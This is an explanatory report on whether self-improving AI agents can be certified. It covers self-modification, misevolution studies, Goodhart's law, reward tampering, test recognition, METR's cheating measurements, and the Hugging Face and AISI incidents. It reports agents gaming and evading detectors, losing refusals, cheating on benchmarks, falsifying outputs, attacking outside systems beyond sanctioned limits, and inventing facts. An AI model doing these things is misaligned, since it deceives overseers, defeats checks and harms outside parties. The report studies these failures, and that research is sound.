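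With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an agent can earn at most 100 from any point. Its possible loss grows from 0.01 at the first step to about 1.5 at step 500, and reaches the full 100 soon after step 900. This happens because discounting makes a loss that begins 500 steps from now count today for less than 1% of its size, so an agent that tolerates slightly inferior choices may accept a change that makes it lose far more later.

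An agent that has slightly wrong beliefs and goals, but always picks the best action according to them, does not deteriorate in this way. Self-modification adds nothing to its worst-case loss, though that loss can be large from the start. Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases, for agents that can modify themselves without limit and that nobody corrects. They don't predict that an actual agent would do so badly, but a certifier can't rule it out from the agent's near-perfect choices alone.

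### From proof to benchmark

A more cautious design would let a system change itself only after proving that the change will help. Schmidhuber proposed such a program in 2003. According to *Gödel Machines*, the program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, initial code and utility function. It can rewrite any part of its code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful and that it would not do better to keep looking for another one.

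A machine like this could keep a certified property through any number of rewrites, as long as the utility function captured the property and the axioms were true. An overheating chip could make the axioms false. A rewrite that handed future decisions to a new proof searcher could also run into the Löbian obstacle. In practice, useful proofs are rarely available. For example, whether a coding agent benefits from a new testing tool depends on how its model was trained and what tasks it gets.

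Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with test results. Their system starts with one simple coding agent and builds up an archive of descendants:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
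4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts more, and the most promising agents on one benchmark attempt 200.
5. Every agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

Only the agent's own code could change, while the language model, the benchmark and the rule for picking parents stayed fixed. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench, the best agent solved 50% of that benchmark's software problems, up from 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves finer editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and choose among them.

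Much of this improvement was real. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score, even though its search had not used Polyglot tasks. But the search also inflated the scores it used for selection. The best Polyglot agent solved 38% of the 50 tasks in the search and only 30.7% of the full benchmark. Selection tends to inflate scores because it favors lucky results. If 80 versions all had a true success rate of 40% and each attempted 50 tasks, the best would typically score around 56%. A certifier therefore needs to test the winning version on new tasks.

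Selection can also reward cheating. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve an agent that would stop inventing tool results. The underlying model sometimes wrote out a command and its output as plain text without running anything, and in one case reported that six tests had passed. To detect this, the researchers inserted markers whenever the agent really used a tool and checked whether the model copied those markers into its own text.

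One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the markers that the detector looked for, against instructions, so the detector had nothing to find even though the model could still invent results. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that such gaming happened more often when the code was visible. Another agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating, so keeping only the highest scorer would have meant keeping the worse solution.

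Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in sandboxes and found no evidence of harmful behaviour, but they acknowledge that repeated self-improvement could amplify a fault over generations if the benchmark leaves out safety. Higher coding scores give a certifier no reason to think that the agent still asks before deleting files.

Some other systems have fewer fixed parts. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task, so an evaluator has no natural pause to test a change before the agent first uses it.

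### Agents that became less safe as they learned

Researchers have begun to measure what happens to safety when agents learn from their own work. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use the word "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to harmful results nobody intended. They looked at changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow, which is the sequence of steps it follows. The clearest comparisons before and after come from tests that asked agents to write harmful code:

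| What changed | Model | Refused before | Refused after | Harmful code before | Harmful code after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow | Qwen2.5-72B | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The agent in the first row had only summarised strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. The agent in the second row had evolved a workflow that made three attempts and combined them into a final answer. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed attempt, which can be the most dangerous one when the request is harmful.

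Changes to weights had a similar effect. Shao and colleagues tested models with 7 to 70 billion parameters after each had trained on data it generated itself, and all of them became less safe. An agent that had practised using a computer lost its earlier caution about phishing sites. The evidence on tools is different because it has no "before" figure for comparison. Across eight models and 25 cases built around known security flaws, agents made and reused tools unsafely 65.5% of the time on average.

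Safety declined gradually as models retrained, but it collapsed suddenly in a simulated customer-service job. The agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and learned that refunds please customers. By round 60 it was offering them freely. An evaluator who tested the agent at round 50 would have seen no warning of this. This was a single simulation with ten test queries at each check, so the exact round is unreliable.

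Simple remedies helped only partly. When the researchers told the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9% but remained far below its original level.

A before-and-after comparison can't always show that learning caused a particular failure, since agents also vary by chance. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by running each learning agent beside a copy that could not update itself. The agents worked as personal assistants for a fictional user, with linked records of email, health, money and travel. They first did ordinary tasks that rewarded efficiency or completeness, during which the learning agents could revise their instructions, memory procedures or tools. The researchers then stopped the updates and gave the agents new tasks, each with a safe way to complete it.

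The experiment used Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. Learning raised the task completion rate in all but one combination of model and update type. In every combination, it also led to safety failures that the paired agent avoided, such as giving an outsider information that had been appropriate in an earlier task. Das and colleagues searched for these failures by rewriting the tasks up to five times, so the results show that such failures exist, but not how common they are in normal use. Kimi K2.5 also judged whether an earlier update had caused each failure.

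*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) follows one kind of update, the saved skill, from the task that produced it to the task that reused it. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to write a script that sends private settings files to a team server and to save it as the standard method. Much later, someone asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent sends the files out again.

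The researchers tested 21 combinations of agent and learning method, all on the model MiniMax-M2.7. They alternated malicious tasks with harmless ones, then started a new session that kept only the saved skills. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session even though every request in it was harmless. The researchers tested remedies on one agent, and checking skills both when it saved them and when it retrieved them cut the rate of harm from 21.3% to 4.0%. These rates would probably be lower for an agent that only trusted staff can instruct, because the experiment included malicious tasks.

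### How risk adds up over many updates

If each update independently has a 99% chance of preserving the certified property, the chance that the property survives $n$ updates is $0.99^n$, or about 37% after 100 updates.

| Risk per update | After 10 updates | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that saves a note after every task could make 100 updates in a day, though most would carry far less risk than a new set of weights. To keep the chance that any of the 100 goes wrong to 1%, the company can allow each a risk of only about 0.01%. This limit works even if the updates are not independent, because the chance that at least one goes wrong is never greater than the sum of their separate risks.

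By the 3/n rule, it takes about 30,000 trials without a failure to support a failure rate of 0.01%. A trial here is a complete run of the update process, in which the agent learns from a new sample of experience and the evaluator then checks the property. Running 30,000 tasks on one updated agent measures only how often that version fails. Each update starts from a different version, so 100 updates would need three million trials unless the evaluator can argue that the updates are alike.

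The company can do much better by checking each update and undoing the bad ones. If 1% of updates break the property and the check catches 99% of those, the remaining risk is 0.01%. An evaluator could support the 1% figure by thoroughly examining 300 ordinary updates and finding none broken, and the 99% figure by running the check on 300 deliberately broken updates and finding that it catches them all. This takes 600 trials instead of 30,000. The saving depends on the broken updates resembling those the agent would produce, and the combined figure has only 90% confidence.

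The check also has to compare each version with the one the evaluator approved. If it instead compares each version with the previous one and accepts a drop of half a percentage point as noise, 100 updates could lower a refusal rate by 50 points without failing the check. The gradual decline that Shao and colleagues saw in retrained models could go unnoticed this way.

### Approving changes in advance

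Regulators already have to deal with products that change after approval. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification" (Article 43(4)). Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

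The high-risk duties do not apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed them. Systems in the categories listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). High-risk AI inside other products must comply from 2 August 2028 (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026).

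Leaseurope notes that systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. A lender could plan for its system to refit its weights each month on new repayment records, within stated limits on accuracy and bias, and these updates would probably fall under the exception. If the system instead learned to use applicants' social-media posts, which the lender had not planned for, the lender would first have to notice the change and might then need a new assessment.

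The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. The FDA published guidance in December 2024 and a further version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. A manufacturer submits the plan with its original application. The plan should describe the intended modifications, how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024), the manufacturer can then make the authorised changes without a new marketing application.

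In both systems, approval can cover a range of future versions and a procedure for checking them. A plan for the server agent might let it save notes about file locations and disk use, but not about permissions, and require each batch of notes to pass a set of deletion tests. Any other change would need a new approval. A narrower plan makes the certificate stronger but lets the agent learn less. A plan is harder to write for an agent that can edit its own code, because the agent chooses its changes as it works and its owner may not be able to list them beforehand.

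### What it costs to freeze the system

The company could instead forbid all changes by keeping the weights and instructions fixed and clearing the agent's memory after every job. The system running would then be the one that was certified. But the server's software, its users and the threats to it would keep changing, so the agent would gradually end up working in conditions its test didn't cover.

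The theorem that an agent does worse if it stops learning applies to an agent whose goal is interactivity, so we can't infer from it how much a particular business would lose by freezing its agent. The experiments suggest that the loss varies. In the study by Mao and colleagues, learning improved performance on harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations, so the owner would have lost nothing on this measure by freezing the agent in the other six.

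Suppose a company is deciding how often to update an agent that handles 300,000 tasks a month. Changes in the world raise the agent's failure rate by 0.01 percentage points each month until the company updates it. Each update reverses the whole increase, but has a 1% chance of introducing a fault that causes 24,000 failures before anyone fixes it, so these faults cause an average of 240 failures per update.

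| Time between updates | Extra failures a month from being out of date | From faulty updates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 15 | 240 | 255 |
| 4 months | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| 12 months | 180 | 20 | 200 |

Updating every four months is the best of these choices. If the company adds a check that catches nine in ten faulty updates, frequent updates become safer and the monthly schedule becomes the best, with 39 extra failures a month. The averages would be a poor guide if a faulty update could do something much worse than an ordinary failure, such as publishing every customer's records. A company with that risk might reasonably accept an outdated agent.

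The company may not be able to freeze the system completely. A provider can withdraw a rented model, and a new security flaw may force a change to the scaffold within hours. As a middle course between freezing the agent and letting it change itself freely, the company can let it propose changes without applying them. The agent writes its lessons to a separate file that it doesn't read, and once a month the company tests them as a batch and releases a new version. This turns thousands of small updates into 12 a year, but the agent may repeat a mistake for several weeks before it can use what it learned.

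The company should also keep every earlier version so that it can restore one, as Zhang and colleagues could with their archive. Restoring a version recovers the agent's files but can't recall an email or cancel a delivered order. It also brings back any weakness the update had fixed.

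## Can a test be sealed off from the agent it tests?

A company that retests its agent after every change relies on the test itself to stay the same. The 3/n bound relies on this too, because it assumes that the system cannot affect the scorer. Evaluators try to meet that assumption by sealing the test off from the agent, but there is a general argument that they can never fully succeed:

1. A test has to give the agent tasks, record what it does and score the record. Machines or people do this work, so the test is part of the physical world.
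2. The agent is part of the same world, and something connects it to the test. At a minimum, tasks have to reach the agent and answers have to reach the scorer.
3. A capable agent can use this connection to learn about the test, and sometimes to raise its score without doing the task well.
4. If training has rewarded the agent for high scores, it may do so when it gets the chance.
5. A high score is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for an agent outside the world.

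It is hard to deny that tests are physical or that answers have to reach the scorer. What an agent can do with that connection, and whether it will, are empirical questions, and the answers differ between agents. For example, a program that only sorts numbers will never look for its scorer.

### Goodhart's law

A test score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the evaluator wants. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a proxy tends to become a worse guide once someone optimises it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this happens. Suppose the company wants a well-maintained server and judges its agent by the amount of free disk space.

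| Form | Why the proxy fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high score also means choosing a lucky error | The company tries ten agents and keeps the one with the most free space, which happened to have a quiet month |
| Extremal | The proxy reaches values at which it no longer tracks the goal | The agent frees as much space as it can by deleting the database |
| Causal | An action raises the proxy without affecting the goal | The agent rents a bigger disk and leaves the old clutter on it |
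| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the choice of proxy | A contractor who earns money for each gigabyte freed fills the disk with junk, then deletes it |

The contractor resembles the cobra breeders in a famous older story, which Manheim and Garrabrant repeat with some doubt about its truth. In the story, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed them.

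The regressional form is the mildest. In its simplest model, the proxy $M$ is the goal $G$ plus random noise:

$$M = G + \text{noise}$$

If true ability and measurement error both follow a bell curve and vary by the same amount, an agent that scores 20 points above average is, on average, only about 10 points better. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, and note that Bayesian reasoning can correct for this kind of error. They consider the extremal form of Goodhart's law harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger. An evaluator may still get some warning, since the proxy moves outside the range of earlier data.

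Causal and adversarial failures can occur without warning. On every server the company has examined, free space and good maintenance may have gone together because tidying up was the only way anyone had gained space. Those records contain no agent that rented a bigger disk, so even a careful analysis would find free space to be a reliable proxy for good maintenance. The failure starts only when an agent finds this other way to gain space, and even then the amount of free space can stay within its usual range.

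An agent has to search to find such a route, and stronger optimisation makes it more likely to succeed. Suppose one plan in 10,000 contains a loophole that earns an enormous score. An agent that considers ten plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding one. An agent that considers 100,000 plans will almost certainly find one, and will pick it because nothing else scores as well. In a test of the weaker agent, the proxy would have appeared to work.

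The damage this does depends on how large the proxy's rare errors can be. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the form that applies depends on the tail of the gap between goal and proxy, which is how likely very large gaps are. Evaluators rarely have data on that tail because such cases are rare.

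Experiments on weaker models can therefore be a poor guide to stronger ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied what happens when a language model optimises the score another model gives it. The paper says its results probably don't include adversarial effects, because the models "are not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies", and it therefore advises caution in extrapolating the results.

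### An agent that can move its own reward

Reward tampering occurs when an agent interferes with the signal meant to guide its behavior. Standard reinforcement learning excludes this by assuming that the reward is beyond the agent's control. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) calls this the secure feedback assumption and describes a simulated world built at DeepMind without it.

In their formal model, a supervisor gives the true feedback $D$, but the agent observes

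$$\tilde{D} = c(S, K, D)$$

where $S$ is the state of the world, $K$ is the question the agent asked the supervisor and $c$ is whatever the world does to the answer on its way. In the standard picture, $\tilde{D}$ always equals $D$.

In the simulation, an agent moves around a 3D room collecting apples, and its reward is the distance between two blocks on the floor. After each step, the supervisor moves one of the blocks to show the new reward, but the agent can also push or carry the blocks, which changes the reading. If it moves the block that the supervisor adjusts, the reading is false only until the next adjustment, but if it moves the other one, every later reading is wrong.

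An agent that learned from these rewards in the usual way went straight to the blocks, carried them off and ignored the apples. An agent that imitated a demonstrator ignored the blocks. A third agent received advice on the long-term value of each action and tried to maximise that value one step at a time. It collected apples until it came close to a block, then picked up the block.

Kumar and colleagues could measure how far the observed feedback differed from the true feedback, but they had no principled way to tell active tampering from carelessness. For example, an agent may knock over a block simply because it is on the way to an apple. Evaluators face the same difficulty when a real agent deletes a log file.

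### Asking about one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposed a remedy in which the agent, at each step, takes one action and asks the supervisor about another, drawn independently from the same policy. The agent learns only from the supervisor's answer about that second action.

Suppose the supervisor would rate an apple 1 and moving a block 0, but moving a block adds 10 to the next answer. An ordinary agent sees 1 for the apple and 10 for the block, so it learns to move blocks. A decoupled agent might move a block half the time, whichever action it asks about. It then sees 1 or 11 when it asks about the apple, an average of 6, and 0 or 10 when it asks about the block, an average of 5. The tampering raises both averages by 5, so the apple stays one point ahead and the agent learns to prefer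 it.

Uesato and colleagues tested the idea in the room with the apples. They counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback was ever off by more than a fixed amount. The table shows the results, including those for two versions of the remedy that use different learning algorithms.

| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| From rewards it could alter | 78% | 1.0 |
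| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| From approval of the action it took (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| From decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| From approval of the action it took (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| From decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| From rewards it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row shows that an agent with nothing to gain from the blocks still disturbs them in 6% of episodes, so the better version of the remedy did as well as could be expected. But most of the improvement came before decoupling, because agents that learned from approval looked only one step ahead and so never went out of their way to reach a block. Uesato and colleagues caution that this short-sightedness may not be enough in other tasks.

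The detector's failure is a warning for evaluators. The detector caught every episode of tampering when Uesato and colleagues tried it on an agent that had not trained against it. An agent that did train against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The proof that decoupling works covers only tampering that adds the same amount to every answer. If an agent could persuade its supervisor that moving blocks is a good idea, only the answers about blocks would change, and the agent would learn to move them. No method works against all tampering, since an action that replaced every answer with the same number would leave the agent nothing to learn from. The supervisor also has to foresee an action's long-term effects from a description of it. In the experiments, a network that had already learned the task did this. Decoupling also applies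 only during training, so it doesn't help a certifier who receives an agent that somebody else has trained.

### When a model recognises a test

An agent can change the result of a test without touching it, by recognising the test and behaving differently. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. What the agent observes includes the signs of a test, such as a fictional company whose files all relate to one dilemma.

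In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, published measurements from part of the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. OpenAI extended them in a March 2026 post, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. The researchers gave the model alignment tests, which check whether it behaves as its developers intend, for example by reporting honestly that it could not finish a task. Over a stretch of reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, the share of cases in which the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. This training included no alignment tests and came before safety training. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability, so the model hadn't started to call everything an alignment test.

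The effect on a failure rate can be small or large. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in a share $q$ of ordinary cases but never in a test it recognises, and recognises a share $a$ of tests. The evaluator then measures

$$(1-a)\,q$$

If $q$ is 1% and the agent recognises 20.6% of tests, the evaluator measures 0.79%, which is close enough for most purposes. If it recognises 95% of them, the evaluator measures 0.05%, a twentieth of the true rate. That agent would have a 22% chance of a clean record over 3,000 runs.

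The 20.6% figure includes only reasoning the model wrote down, and later training can change what a model writes. OpenAI calls reasoning about graders or monitors outside the scenario "metagaming". In a test where the model had a motive to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of cases to 2.7% between the end of capability training and release, and misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about graders. In another test, with an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

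Recognising a test doesn't always improve behaviour. OpenAI describes how a model might correctly identify an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following instructions, when the right response is to refuse them. In many of the tests, the rate of misbehaviour stayed high or rose while metagaming was common. So an evaluator who learns that a model recognised a test knows that the result may be misleading, but not in which direction.

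### Three results for one model

Cheating can leave an evaluator with a score that has no agreed meaning, as METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. The time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts:

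| How cheating counts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (METR discards those attempts) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

Counting a cheated attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model for finding a bug. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, so the interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

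METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It believes the model is not far beyond other leading systems, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared with it. It also thinks the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate isn't a fixed property of the model. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result of the review, but advises against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

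The confidence intervals measure uncertainty in the model's results once someone has decided what counts as a result, so they can't show which row is right. For a certificate, that decision has to come before the test and should be based on the property being certified. A company that wants to know whether an agent does honest work should count cheating as failure, while one that wants to know how dangerous an agent could be might reasonably count some cheating as success.

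### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating on a cybersecurity benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the findings of two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, who spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents then joined the attack.

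METR found that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the benchmark's scorer worked, rather than to find the answers to the agents' tasks. Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, so they could pass only by deceiving the scorer. They also believed that the scorer would check how they had arrived at their answers. As far as METR knows, the scorer made no such check, and the agents could already have passed by cheating.

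The incident is relevant to the general argument because the scorer was both part of the agents' world and the reason for their behaviour. The agents' beliefs about the scorer affected what they did, even though those beliefs were wrong. The incident also affected the record an evaluator would use to find out what had happened. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained some output that an agent had deliberately falsified, though every case METR saw was small in scale. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary with the same title that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

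The numbers don't show how often agents misbehave, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and METR analysed only those that took part in the message exchange. The main model involved was an internal one, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. METR also had to rely for much of the reading on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, and it did not assess OpenAI's safeguards.

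### The UK institute's 122 runs

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer refused it. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

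These figures imply that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. This is not a failure rate for the product, because to measure the most that the models could do, AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given the agents internet access. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had what they needed. The runs were also not independent, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. One agent's behaviour therefore made similar behaviour by others more likely.

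AISI cannot yet say how much the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. If they did, the test may have made them look worse than they would be in ordinary use. The test affected the outside world in either case.

### Would better isolation solve the problem?

A strong reply to both incidents is that the tests were badly sealed and evaluators should seal them better. OpenAI's agents could not have organised an attack together without a way to communicate. AISI had given its agents internet access, which is how they reached the public, and it reports that none of them tried to break out of the sandbox. AISI now plans to restrict access more finely, watch tests as they run and check that agents can solve each task by the intended route. Kumar and colleagues also accept that careful design can make feedback secure in some cases. For example, a robot can't alter its reward if the computer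 that calculates the reward is in another building and the robot's only connection to that computer is through its work.

Isolating an agent still leaves it connected to the test, because the scorer has to receive the agent's answer. That answer alone may be enough to mislead the scorer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the example of a scorer that has learned to favour long answers, because informative answers in its training data tended to be long. Even a completely isolated model could raise its score by writing more without adding anything useful.

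How much this matters depends on the task. If the agent has to sort a list, a short program on a separate machine can check the result, and the agent has almost no way to influence the check except by sorting the list. If the agent advises a person who also rates the advice, it can't do the task without influencing its scorer. Kumar and colleagues expect tampering to be hardest to avoid in cases like this, where the agent needs to interact with the source of its feedback to do its work.

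Sealing a test can also make it easier for the agent to recognise. If a purchasing agent hears only from sellers inside a small network, and its payments never reach a bank, it has evidence that it isn't in a real market. The evaluator could simulate the sellers and the bank more convincingly, but an agent that knows more about markets than the simulation's designers may still notice the difference. The sealed test would also leave out how real sellers react, which the company needs to know, but giving the agent access to real sellers brings back the risk to outsiders.

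Sealing off a test also doesn't show why an agent behaved well in it. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. If future models cheated much less, METR might become more worried, since the models could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional pre-release evaluation can't check for this, because the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

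## What can still be shown about a system in an open environment?

Despite the difficulties described so far, being embedded does not by itself make a system impossible to approve. Aviation authorities approve aircraft for weather that nobody has tested them in, examiners license drivers after a short drive on a few streets, and supervisors let banks trade against people who try to profit at their expense. Pilots, drivers and bankers are all embedded agents who lack a complete model of the world and keep learning on the job.

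### What aircraft, drivers and banks have that AI agents lack

An aircraft certificate works partly because air will behave the same way next year as today. It also covers only an operating envelope, the stated range of weights, speeds, altitudes and other conditions in which the aircraft may fly. Designs change slowly, and a manufacturer needs approval for a significant change. Crews report faults, investigators recover flight recorders after a crash, and the manufacturer and airline can be liable for the damage.

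The reporting matters because approval sometimes goes wrong. In 2018 and 2019, two approved Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software acted on a faulty sensor reading and pushed the nose down. Investigators had a record of each flight, and regulators used their power to ground the model around the world.

A driving test provides little statistical evidence. If a learner handles 30 junctions without a mistake, the 3/n rule only puts the failure rate below about 10% per junction. Examiners can accept this because learners are people, who see what other people see, don't want to get hurt, and will probably slow down in fog even if they were tested in sunshine. Littlewood and Strigini argued that demonstrating very high reliability requires this kind of confidence before testing begins. Nobody has as much of it for a language-model agent, which may pass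 a hard test and then make up a distance because a tool is missing.

Banks are the closest comparison, because markets react to them and several banks can make the same mistake at once. Supervisors require a bank to hold capital against losses, inspect it for as long as it operates and, in many countries, make sure that depositors have insurance, but they do not certify that it will never fail. The owner of an AI agent could similarly cap what the agent can lose and set money aside for anyone it harms.

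| What approval relies on | Aircraft | AI agent in an open environment |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rules | Air and metal behave as they did in the test | Disks do too, but sellers, users and attackers learn |
| Slow change | A new design takes years | A new model can arrive within weeks |
| Bounded operating envelope | Limits on weight, speed and altitude | Feasible for a narrow agent, difficult for a general one |
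| Incident reporting | Long established | New, and partly voluntary |
| Liability | Long established | Courts have had few cases to decide |

The commentator thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra.

An owner can give an agent in an open environment something like an operating envelope by strictly limiting what it can do. This is one of two settings that Reid and colleagues consider for such agents. For example, a purchasing agent might be able to buy only printer paper, only from approved sites and for no more than $200 a month. A general-purpose agent with a browser and a credit card has no such envelope.

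So a system can be approved without a complete model of the world, but only under conditions that many AI agents don't yet meet. Four approaches try to compensate for these unmet conditions.

### Trying the agent in the real world

The most direct approach is to let the agent do a real task and watch closely. Kapoor and colleagues call this an open-world evaluation. They classify evaluations along five dimensions, none of which is decisive:

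- **Openness:** whether the agent deals with live users, services or platforms.
- **Complexity and duration:** whether the task would take a person days or weeks and has many steps that depend on one another.
- **Number of tasks:** whether there are few enough for people to inspect each one.
- **Human intervention:** whether people may help with obstacles unrelated to the ability under test.
- **Method of evaluation:** whether the result comes mainly from reading the agent's logs or from a single score over many runs.

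The survey covers ten evaluations from February 2025 to March 2026. In one, an agent playing a Pokémon game got stuck in the same place for about 80 hours. In another, the agent that ran Anthropic's office shop gave away stock after journalists manipulated it. Two coding agents were told to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both gamed the goal when they worked alone, but one succeeded with human guidance.

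The App Store experiment by Kapoor and colleagues shows what such a run can reveal. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes for $25. It then spent roughly $975 checking on Apple's review, which took ten days. People intervened five times, in four cases because of Apple's rules or a software crash. Partway through the wait, without prompting, the agent handed the checks to subagents and began keeping shorter memory files, which cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

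A test that recorded only whether Apple published the app would have missed this change to the agent's own memory and the fictional phone number that the agent gave Apple. Apple's approval was also a coarse measure of quality, since the app had a sound switch that did nothing and a screenshot with visible formatting errors.

Realistic evaluations are hard to repeat many times. One success in one run rules out, with 95% confidence, only success rates below 5%. At about $1,000 each, 3,000 runs would have cost the researchers about $3 million and required them to send Apple's reviewers 3,000 apps. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend using open-world evaluations to find out what an agent can do, not to measure how reliably it does it. A single run in which an agent invents information can still refute a claim that it never does.

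They also told the agent that it was being evaluated. This does little harm to a test of ability, because an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can. But telling the agent could change the behaviour that a test of honesty is meant to measure.

Outsiders bear some of the risk. Agents in AI Village, a long-running project in the survey, tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. As precautions, Kapoor and colleagues stopped their two rehearsals before submission, checked on the agent daily, and warned Apple four weeks before publishing their findings. Even so, nobody noticed the invented phone number until people read the logs. The team also recommends a second agent that watches the first and flags problems as they happen.

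### Promises that hold under stated assumptions

An owner who can't test a system in every situation can try to prove how it will behave in all situations that meet some condition. An assume-guarantee contract specifies what must be true of a component's surroundings and what the component will do if it is. Engineers use these contracts to check a large system one part at a time.

Suppose a server has 100 gigabytes of disk space. A backup agent works from midnight to 6 a.m., a report agent works the rest of the day, and nothing else writes to the disk.

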